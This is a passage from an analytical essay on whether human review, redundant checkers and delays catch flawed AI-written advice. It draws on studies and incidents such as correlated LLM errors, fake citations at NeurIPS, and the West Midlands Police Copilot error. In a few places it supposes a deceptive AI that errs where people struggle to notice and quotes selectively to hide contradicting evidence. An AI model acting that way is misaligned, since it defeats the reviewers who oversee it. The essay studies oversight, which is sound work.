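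*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured how much people checked an automated system's diagnoses. The 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where one task was to compare the diagnoses with the raw data. Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average. People who believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses, and that only the team's result would count, checked 85. At least one of the two partners checked 125, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

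Two people who each checked 112 independently would together cover about 137. The pairs achieved roughly half of the possible gain and lost the rest because each partner did less. The experiment had too few participants to rule out that the remaining gain was real.

In Cymek's later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who had a partner and expected no feedback on their own performance found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their combined teams did no better than individuals. When people with a partner expected individual feedback, they checked about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals.

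The county's reviewers may be in much the same position as the people who expected no individual feedback, because the proposal passes or fails as a whole and nobody records which reader looked at the maintenance history. However, monitoring a machine is different from reading a report, and a professional engineer has more at stake than a student.

### Asking another AI

An official who wants a second opinion could ask a model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often different models make the same mistake in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from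 the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The mistakes that accurate models still make may therefore be harder for another accurate model to catch.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent votes:

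9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

Under this formula, even an unlimited number of such models would count as only about 2.6 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas independent models would have been wrong in about 0.02%. Kohli estimates that groups of people were roughly twice as independent. The human majority is a debatable standard for the sentence pairs that were ambiguous, but the models' errors were just as correlated on a task with definite answers.

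The panel included models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors remained correlated both across two kinds of AI judge and when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier model.

Choosing a different brand may therefore help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two readers both accept a false claim:

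P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the readers' separate chances of accepting a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the five-reader example, any two readers have a correlation of 0.25, so the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.31, as in the table. Kohli measured a correlation higher than 0.25, so the invented blind spot is not exaggerated for AI readers.

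Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But different-family pairs jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and did slightly worse than same-family pairs with a second kind of classifier. Choosing an accurate checker helped more than choosing one from a different family.

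They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking models about both a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and also that it is larger, they share a mistake. But the test misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Several models can still be useful if people investigate their disagreements instead of taking a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a person who looked into every disagreement would have had a chance to catch nearly all the errors. That could be a lot of work,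 since Kohli's nine models disagreed on 68% of items.

Some disagreement among advisers is a good sign. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that if 20 independent advisers were each right 90% of the time, the majority would almost always be correct, but at least two advisers would disagree with it on 61% of questions. If real advisers hardly ever disagree, the questions may be easy, or the advisers may be repeating one another's errors.

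People who consult an AI separately can also end up making more similar choices. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which this happened even though the AI slanted its advice towards each person's existing view. Good information can have the same effect, so convergence isn't necessarily harmful. But agreement between two officials is weaker evidence if both have asked a chatbot.

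### Invented references in peer review

Peer review at scientific conferences tests the claim outside the laboratory, because several experts read each paper before it appears. NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, assigns at least three reviewers to each submission. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reported that the company GPTZero had found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted for the 2025 conference. Some of these references listed authors or papers that do not exist, and a few named "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" as authors. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports at least 100 confirmed inventions in 51 of the 4,841 papers that GPTZero checked.

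GPTZero sells software for detecting such references and benefits from the publicity, but it says a human expert reviewed every reference the software flagged. The NeurIPS board did not dispute the finding in its statement to Fortune. It said it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations in 2025, and that incorrect references in 1.1% of papers would not necessarily invalidate the papers' content.

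The 1.1% doesn't measure how often reviewers miss invented references, because nobody has reported how many rejected papers contained them or how many were caught in review. Reviewers may have stopped most of them. But each of the 50 or so papers got past its authors and at least three reviewers, even though anyone could have found the flaw by searching for a title. Most reviewers probably don't look up references.

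According to GPTZero, ICLR, another large AI conference, responded to similar findings by hiring the company to check references during review. This is sensible, because one checker with a specific task can succeed where several people with a general duty to be careful all fail. ACL, which runs the main language technology conferences, holds authors responsible for the accuracy of everything in their manuscripts in its statement on rejecting papers with invented references.

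Some reviewers have also had an AI do their reading for them. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, the detection company Pangram Labs screened all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some sign of AI use. Pangram reports that its software never confused fully human and fully AI-generated reviews in its own tests. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) adds a little outside support, finding that the software flagged 86% of 58 reviews that paper authors had alleged were AI-generated.

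A typical ICLR paper had about four reviews. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, roughly one paper in five would have had two or more of them. Its authors would seem to have four readers but might really have three or fewer. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that AI-generated reviews gave higher scores than human ones, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, and raised different strengths and weaknesses. Other reviewers and senior members of the conference could see who had written each review, but this was not enough to prevent AI-generated reviews. The laboratory participants who checked carefully had expected somebody to assess what they did.

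*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* also reports a "hivemind effect" among AI reviews. The researchers took 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review and measured how well average scores separated accepted papers from rejected ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, human scores reached 0.82, AI scores 0.71, and all the reviews together 0.88. This suggests that AI reviews may add something to human ones, though part of the improvement could come from averaging more scores. The test also measures agreement with the conference's decisions, which the reviews had influenced, rather than the papers' quality.

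### What separate evidence adds

Extra readers can still help. Suppose the county replaces one of its five readers with an outsider who also misses half of all flaws, but whose misses are unrelated to those of the other four. The chance that everyone misses a flaw falls from 20.6% to 10.8%, a bigger improvement than the county would get by adding any number of people who have only the same twelve pages. The outsider doesn't need to be cleverer than the others, and could be a retired inspector who remembers the repairs or a clerk with the maintenance records.

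Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. They simulated it with more than 41,000 human judgements from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. In every dataset, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

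But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who had seen the advice. People who had already reached the right answer usually kept it when the AI contradicted them, whereas a fresh tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The cases that misled the AI were often hard for people too. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

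The friction argument matters most when the AI is wrong, and a deceptive system could be wrong mainly where people find it hard to tell. An organisation worried about this could investigate every disagreement between a person and the AI instead of letting one more person settle it. This extra safety would take a lot of work, because the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases in Berger and colleagues' datasets.

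### The EU's rule of two people

The European Union's AI Act requires more than one person to check the output of some AI systems. Article 14(5) covers high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face in a crowd with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule doesn't cover ordinary written advice, so it would not require a second reader for the bridge report.

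Article 14 also requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the law for placing this duty on the provider, because the bias also depends on how the organisation using the system arranges the work. Skitka's training results give the awareness rule some support. People who had learned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many of the problems that the aid had failed to announce.

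Two people who both confirm a match may not have judged it independently. Each verifier should examine the original images and record an answer before learning what the other decided, and neither should use the same software to check their answer. The organisation should also track each person's accuracy, for example by mixing in matches that it knows to be false. This would give people a reason not to rely on their partner, and would show how often both make the same mistake.

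Even then, some errors would fool both people. The software searches a large database for the face that looks most similar, so its false matches will tend to be lookalikes, and two careful people in separate rooms may both confirm one. At least one of them needs a different kind of evidence, such as a record showing that the matched person was in another city that day.

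## What organisational review stops

A reviewer differs from an ordinary reader in having a duty to examine the text, a standard to compare it with, the power to reject it, and something to lose by approving a bad text. Without the power to reject, checking stops nothing. Two people who check a facial recognition match against different evidence, for example, can't stop a false match if neither can reject it.

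A finance officer who is copied in on the bridge proposal is only a reader, who might spot the flaw but won't be questioned for missing it. An engineer who must certify that the new schedule is safe, and whose licence depends on such certificates, is a reviewer. The friction argument relies on people like the engineer. Most organisations have plenty of reviewers on paper, but it is harder to tell how many have the time and the power to do the job.

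### What each step of a sign-off can catch

A careful organisation divides the work. Somebody compares the text with its sources, a specialist judges the reasoning, a lawyer checks that the organisation may do what the text proposes, and a senior person approves it. Each of them can catch different false statements:

| Step | What the reviewer compares the text with | What this can catch | What usually gets through |
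|---|---|---|---|
| Source check | The documents it cites | Invented references, wrong figures, misquotations | Bad reasoning, facts the text leaves out |
| Expert check | Knowledge of the field | Bad reasoning, missing facts, odd numbers | Plausible details the expert has no reason to doubt |
| Legal check | Laws, contracts and the organisation's powers | Wrong claims about what the law allows | Wrong facts, which lawyers often take from the file |
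| Approval | A summary and the earlier signatures | Claims that clash with what the approver knows | Most other errors |

Even a perfect source check would miss the circular argument about the bridges, because every figure in the report is correct. Only the expert check is likely to catch it. A source check would catch an invented inspection statistic, but an engineer may think it sounds about right.

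The approver has the most authority but is the least likely to find a false sentence. An approver can help by asking whether the other steps took place and refusing to sign until they have. Otherwise a missing step is easy to overlook, because the lawyer assumes that somebody has checked the figures and the approver sees a tidy document with three names on it.

### Debt cases in Los Angeles

Research on a court provides one of the best measurements of people reviewing AI text. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, which lets the company collect without a trial. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, such as whether the debt is too old to sue over.

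*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) first measured how well this review worked without AI. In an audit of 188 judgments that the court had granted, 4% had a major defect that should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the court should have reduced the amount. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had a defect serious enough for rejection, but the court had granted all 92.

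The researchers then built an assistant that reads the case file, recommends whether each requirement is satisfied, and links its explanation to quotes from the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave half of them access to the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each.

Students working alone were wrong 11.6% of the time, averaged over seven requirements, compared with 7.3% for the assistant alone and 6.3% for students with the assistant. The assisted students were also about a quarter faster. They caught 17 of the 18 requests that asked for more than the original complaint, while students working alone caught 11.

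Worledge and colleagues report that the assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They measured over-reliance by counting the cases where an assisted student accepted a wrong recommendation about a requirement that an unassisted student had judged correctly. Each requirement had few such cases, but they occurred across the requirements. This count is a sensible measure of the harm done by adding the assistant, but it leaves out the mistakes that unassisted people would also have missed, which get through review too.

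Judging by the averages, review also introduced errors. If the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, fewer than 3.7 of their 6.3 points of error came from accepting the ones they missed. The other 2.5 points or more must come from requirements that the assistant had judged correctly. On those, the students either overruled the assistant or ran out of time, in which case the website marked the requirement as satisfied.

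A reviewer's record on bad cases means little without the same reviewer's record on good ones:

| Reviewer | Refused cases with a serious defect | Refused cases without one |
|---|---|---|
| The court, about four minutes a case | 0% (0 of 6) | 0% (0 of 86) |
| Students alone, up to ten minutes | 73% (8 of 11) | 18% |
| Students with the assistant, up to ten minutes | 82% (9 of 11) | 9% |

A reviewer who refuses good and bad cases at the same rate only adds delay, whatever that rate is. The court's record seems to fit this pattern, but it includes only six bad cases, and a court that normally caught three in ten would still miss all six about 12% of the time. The assisted students did better than the others by a single case.

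In the formula for the chain, the chance that a seriously flawed case gets past review would be 1 for the court, 0.27 for the unassisted students and 0.18 for the assisted students. The friction argument assumes that each stage stops a good share of what reaches it. Here the share ranged from zero at the court, where the reviewers were professionals, to about four fifths among the assisted students.

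Worledge and colleagues think that the students benefited from a written checklist and more time. Their research assistants, who followed detailed guidelines, took 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, 30,000 cases would take about 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000, an increase of roughly three full-time jobs. That seems a small addition, given their estimate that the court may grant over a thousand wrong debt judgments a year.

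Defendants also respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so the person who knows most about the debt and has most to lose usually isn't there to object. Often, nobody is there to object to an internal report either. Nobody's job is to argue against the bridge proposal, and the drivers who will use the bridges don't know about it.

These results may overstate how well review catches deceptive text. The assistant's mistakes were not deliberate, and it could quote only passages that the software had located in the file. A deceptive system could choose accurate quotes and ignore the page that contradicts them. Quotes also help less when a reviewer has to reason about how documents fit together. Six cases had a defect in the record of who had owned the debt, and both groups of students caught three of them.

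Still, the design is worth copying. According to earlier research that Worledge and colleagues cite, people accept more wrong recommendations when an AI explains its reasoning freely, and fewer when it points them to evidence they can check. An official who asks the AI to justify its bridge schedule may just get a more convincing version of the circular argument, so it would be better to ask for the maintenance records.

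### When the amount of text doubles

The Los Angeles court was already short of time before it had AI. Elsewhere, AI is creating the shortage because it makes text much faster to write but not much faster to review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go into the product. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones had not risen.

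At first sight this is good news for review, since twice as much AI-assisted work passed through it without a higher rate of visible failure. But people were doing less of the reviewing:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments each month both before and after the increase, but the number of approvals without a comment doubled. It looks as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention to give and approved the extra changes without it.

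The steady rate of reversals is weak evidence that human review works. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the errors, or human review had never caught many. He and colleagues also warn that the rate doesn't capture defects, incidents or code that will be hard to maintain. Somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and that may happen less often when fewer people read the code. And because each developer made more changes, the number of reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold even though the rate held steady.

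One finding suggests that reviewers did scrutinise the AI's work. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They received slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. Review became thinner for everybody's work because of the volume of changes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a change in public AI projects, covering 224 organisations. The rate was about 80% for changes with no trace of AI. It was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappeared once the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.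 Some organisations have deliberately dropped human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents, which forbids human review of code.

Another response would be to make text harder to submit. Suppose a scientific conference receives far more papers than its reviewers can read, many of them by authors who used AI and don't fully understand the results. The organisers could limit each author to five papers, publish the submissions under the authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work.

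The limit would do little if the extra papers came from many more authors submitting one or two each. The video might help more because it would take time to make and be awkward for somebody who doesn't understand the paper, though it could not show that a result is correct. Making authors' names public would also give them something to lose. A county could do much the same by having the official present the bridge proposal without notes and answer the engineer's questions. An official who can't explain why the bridges survived for twenty years would probably struggle to defend the proposal.

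### A football match that never took place

Overwork doesn't explain every failure. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police had about two months and a team of senior officers to plan for one football match, between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November.

Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a council body that advises on event safety, decided on 16 October that no Maccabi supporters should attend. The police had recommended the ban, mainly because of disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before. A police document dated 23 October, which the group considered the next day, also gave details of a match that never took place, against West Ham in November 2023, which it described as Maccabi's most recent in the UK.

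Craig Guildford, the chief constable at the time, later traced the error in a letter to MPs (Guildford, 2026). On 5 September, he wrote, the force's intelligence manager asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about the club's last UK match. The manager emailed the result that day to the silver commander, the officer responsible for the tactical plan, who added it to the plan. On 17 September, the manager included it in a briefing to the first meeting of the gold group, which sets the strategy. Five weeks later it was in the document for the advisory group. The force's football officer had also searched Google for the answer, but the false match stayed in.

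Anyone checking the sources could have found this error by looking up the fixture. The force had a unit for this kind of work, but the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that some of the material in the document had never passed through the force's intelligence structure. The silver commander wrote the document without the involvement of the officer leading on intelligence, and the most senior level of the force approved it.

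The group decided on the original ban a week before it received the document, so the false match did not cause that decision. Cooke also found that the police's spoken briefings before the decision were largely accurate. The police conduct watchdog, IOPC (2026), describes the later briefing as having "underpinned" the ban, but by Cooke's dates it could only have supported keeping the ban in place.

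Other AI text may have mattered more. Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by a committee of MPs, concluded that some questionable claims about Amsterdam came from an AI search. The police had included them in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision. People also made errors without AI. The police wrote in their document that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200.

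Cooke blamed confirmation bias, meaning that the force gave too much weight to information that supported what it already believed. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause. Officers who already expect trouble are likewise more likely to believe a false claim from an AI.

The police wrote the letter of 10 October to answer a reviewer, the group's chair, who had asked a day earlier for a "slightly more clear rationale". The request was reasonable, but the police responded with more claims instead of better evidence. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for further justification afterwards, which gave the police a chance to harden their case. Reviewers ask for more detail when they are unsure. An AI can supply any amount of it in seconds, so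 a longer answer is now only weak evidence that somebody has done more work.

People outside the force exposed the error. Somebody leaked the document, and in November *The Sunday Times* put some of the document's claims to the Dutch police, who did not recognise them. On 1 December, MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January, he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He also acknowledged at that hearing that the force had not gone back and checked everything its officers had told the advisory group (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

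Meanwhile, a member of the force told the inspectors that the match was an AI hallucination. Guildford learned of the Copilot search on 9 January and corrected his evidence three days later. This was four months after the search and two months after the real match. The MPs found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that Guildford had not known about it, but that others in the force had known by 6 January. In August 2026, the IOPC said it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. It had not yet decided whether any of them should face a disciplinary hearing.

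The elected Police and Crime Commissioner, an outsider whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, did little to review the intelligence. He received several briefings and read documents about Amsterdam. He told the MPs he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, but in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted it.

### When the recommendation is already the decision

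The police only made a recommendation, and the advisory group was formally free to reject it. But Cooke thought the police argued for it so emphatically, with so many senior officers in the room, that the group had little or no choice. It is hard to say who made the decision in a case like this.

The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar question in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied information about her creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

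The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, having a human at the bank might take the whole process outside the rule. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would usually be unable to explain the score and the agency would not have to.

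The ruling is rightly based on what the human does with the score, but it gives no figure for how much influence is too much. Counting how often people follow a recommendation wouldn't settle the matter. The assistant in the Los Angeles study was right about 93% of the time, so a perfect reviewer would have followed it about 93% of the time and a lazy one every time. They would have differed only in the cases where the assistant was wrong. A bank could also make its reviews look independent by telling staff to overrule a few scores at random, which would make its decisions worse.

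The rule also covers only automated processing of personal data, so it does not apply to a report about bridges. A county can still ask whether the outcome would ever have been different without the reviewer.

Lawmakers have often assumed that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Most of the research Green reviewed suggested that people could not reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green argued that the policies therefore fail to help and also do harm, because they give agencies a false sense of security about faulty systems and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the junior employee who was supposed to catch the error.

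The first part of this critique now looks somewhat too pessimistic. The law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes and made fewer errors than either unassisted students or the assistant alone. But they had a checklist, a trainer, ten minutes and a link to the evidence, which few oversight rules guarantee. The second part has held up better, because a reviewer who approves everything would satisfy a rule that only requires a person to make the final decision.

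### When review is more than a signature

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. These conditions also apply to people who review AI text.

The first is causal power, meaning the person can change the outcome. This excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that isn't connected or an objection that everybody ignores by default. The second is epistemic access, or knowing enough to recognise the risk and what to do about it. The advisory group in Birmingham could say no, but it knew about Amsterdam mainly from the people whose recommendation it was reviewing.

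The third condition is self-control. The reviewer must be able to pay attention and follow through on a decision, which is difficult with four minutes for a dozen requirements, or in a job dull enough to make anyone's mind wander. The last is fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer wants to prevent the harm. To the MPs, the West Midlands commissioner appeared to put defending the chief constable ahead of holding him to account.

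Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the organisation has to assign oversight to named people, train them and give them time. They warn against making somebody responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They also distinguish correcting a single output from watching for patterns over weeks or months. Somebody in the county should therefore keep a list of the errors that got past review and change the process when the same kind keeps turning up. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, so a signature alone is not enough.

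Green proposes that government agencies should have to prove this in advance. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would publish its reasons and its evidence that the planned oversight works, and could go ahead only after public review and approval. Requiring this for every AI-written report in a county office would be excessive. But the county could run a simpler test of its own reviewers by occasionally sending them proposals with known flaws among sound ones, and stopping the flawed ones before anybody acts on them.

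The planted flaws should be ones that have already fooled a competent official, since those are the flaws that reach review in practice. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when. Ten flawed proposals would be enough to expose a serious problem. Reviewers who approve all ten probably catch fewer than about one in four flawed proposals. If they reject all ten, the county should also check how many sound proposals they rejected.

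## The time between advice and its execution

Even if every reviewer signs the bridge proposal, the county keeps inspecting its bridges every two years until the next budget begins, nine months later. Many large decisions involve similar delays. Councils set budgets once a year, departments invite bids before they buy anything expensive, bills go through committees, and staff need training before they can follow a new procedure. A defender of the friction argument can say that bad advice usually has no effect for months or years, and that people can catch it in the meantime.

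### A long causal chain

The best-known case that AI takes effect slowly is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their later guide, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, restates the case as "a long causal chain" between better AI and its effects on society. AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a company develops it, so individuals, organisations and governments get many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to hold even if AI systems learn to improve themselves, because many of the limits on the systems' power lie outside them.

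In a talk based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan split the chain into four stages, each with its own speed limits:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Researchers crowd onto the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Users need time to learn, and some uses have to be made safe |
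| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan expected the whole process to take decades. The last stage is the hardest to predict. According to the guide, air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. But they acknowledge that new AI features reach everybody at once, without the delay of the 1990s, when people waited for computers and internet connections to become affordable and learned to use them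 gradually as prices fell.

All this is about how long a technology takes to spread, whereas the friction argument depends on how long people take to act on a piece of advice. A county that already uses AI to write reports has passed through most of Narayanan's stages, and slow adoption in other counties doesn't protect its bridges. Slow adoption limits the total harm while few officials ask an AI for advice, but once they do ask, the only remaining delay is the time their own county takes to act on the answer.

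### How much text turns into results

In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase in coding, each unit of coding led to less than half as many releases as before.

In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, and that share had not grown. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily.

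These figures measure useful output or ordinary use, and friction may not slow harmful advice as much. A new program is useful only if it works with the rest of the product, passes its tests and finds users. Harm often requires much less to go right, and cancelling something is usually quicker than creating it. For the bridge recommendation to take effect, the crews only have to stop coming.

Some harmful advice would meet the same obstacles as good advice. A foolish plan for a new bridge would take years to carry out, and bad code does no harm if nobody releases it. But these steps, like reviewers, are a safeguard only if they remove more of the bad work than of the good, and the gap between coding and releases doesn't show which kind was lost.

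### What a delay can do

A delay sometimes prevents harm because the chance to act passes. For example, an AI might wrongly advise the county to buy a cheap piece of land, but somebody else might buy it before the committee meets. A reader's enthusiasm can also fade during the delay, as it mostly did within months in the debating experiments. But a written proposal persists. Once the new inspection schedule is in the budget, it will take effect even if the official who suggested it has lost interest.

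More often, a delay only postpones the harm. Suppose an AI gives a department one bad proposal every month for ten years, each proposal takes nine months to take effect, and nobody ever spots a problem. None takes effect in the first nine months. After that, one takes effect every month, just as it would have without the delay. By the end of the ten years, 111 of the 120 proposals have taken effect and the other nine are pending.

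The friction argument therefore depends on what people notice while they wait. If somebody has a 5% chance of noticing the flaw in any given month, the chance that nobody notices it in nine months is

0.95⁹ = 0.63,

so the county catches 37% of its bad proposals before they start. If it acted after one month, it would catch 5%. And if the monthly chance is zero, a wait of nine years is no better than a wait of nine days.

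The chance that someone notices a problem in a given month is often close to zero, because a proposal may spend eight of the nine months in a queue where nobody reads it. In other cases the evidence doesn't exist yet. The rust on the county's bridges appears after the crews stop coming, so a longer wait beforehand wouldn't have revealed it.

*AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, is also about what people do with the time between advice and its execution. It compares AI with markets and bureaucracies. All three make a complicated world manageable by simplifying it, and all three lose information in the process. A county's table of bridge failures, for example, simplifies by leaving out the repairs.

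Farrell and Shalizi argue that the inefficient way orders travel down a bureaucracy has advantages. Junior officials often know local circumstances that their superiors don't, and if they have some leeway they can adapt a policy to fit. A foreman who knows that one bridge floods every spring might go on checking it whatever the new schedule says. According to earlier research quoted in the essay, an official who meets an odd case uses it to understand the policy better, while an algorithm applies its existing categories, possibly with too much confidence.

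The same leeway lets officials make things worse. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests. The central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Many layers of officials separated the fields from the capital, but those officials had reasons to pass on false information. Extra layers help when the people in them know something relevant and can safely say it.

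### Decisions without a delay

Some decisions have no waiting period. People in the petition experiments could sign almost as soon as the chat ended, and the only delay in most personal decisions is self-imposed.

In an emergency, waiting can itself do harm. If a river is rising at night and an official asks an AI whether a small bridge can carry a bus full of evacuees, the official cannot wait even an hour before acting on the answer. Organisations can prepare by deciding in advance what loads each bridge can safely carry, so that the official can compare the answer with those limits. But this moves the checking earlier, and it works only for emergencies that somebody has foreseen.

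Organisations also deliberately shorten the time between advice and its execution, sometimes because they regard it as waste. Farrell and Shalizi cite a description of military AI in which deliberation over agonising choices counts as "inefficient latency" ("latency" is an engineering term for delay). Two recent American cases show what can happen when officials view ordinary administration similarly.

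### Three weeks to cancel 1,400 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US government agency that pays for research, books and archives. Grant applications normally go through a panel of experts, the agency's staff and an advisory council before the agency's head decides. Grant cancellations were so rare that an official who had worked there for about two decades could remember only a couple.

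On 12 March 2025, two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that year, met the agency's leaders for the first time. By 3 April they had cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), the federal judge in the resulting lawsuits, described how they did it in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

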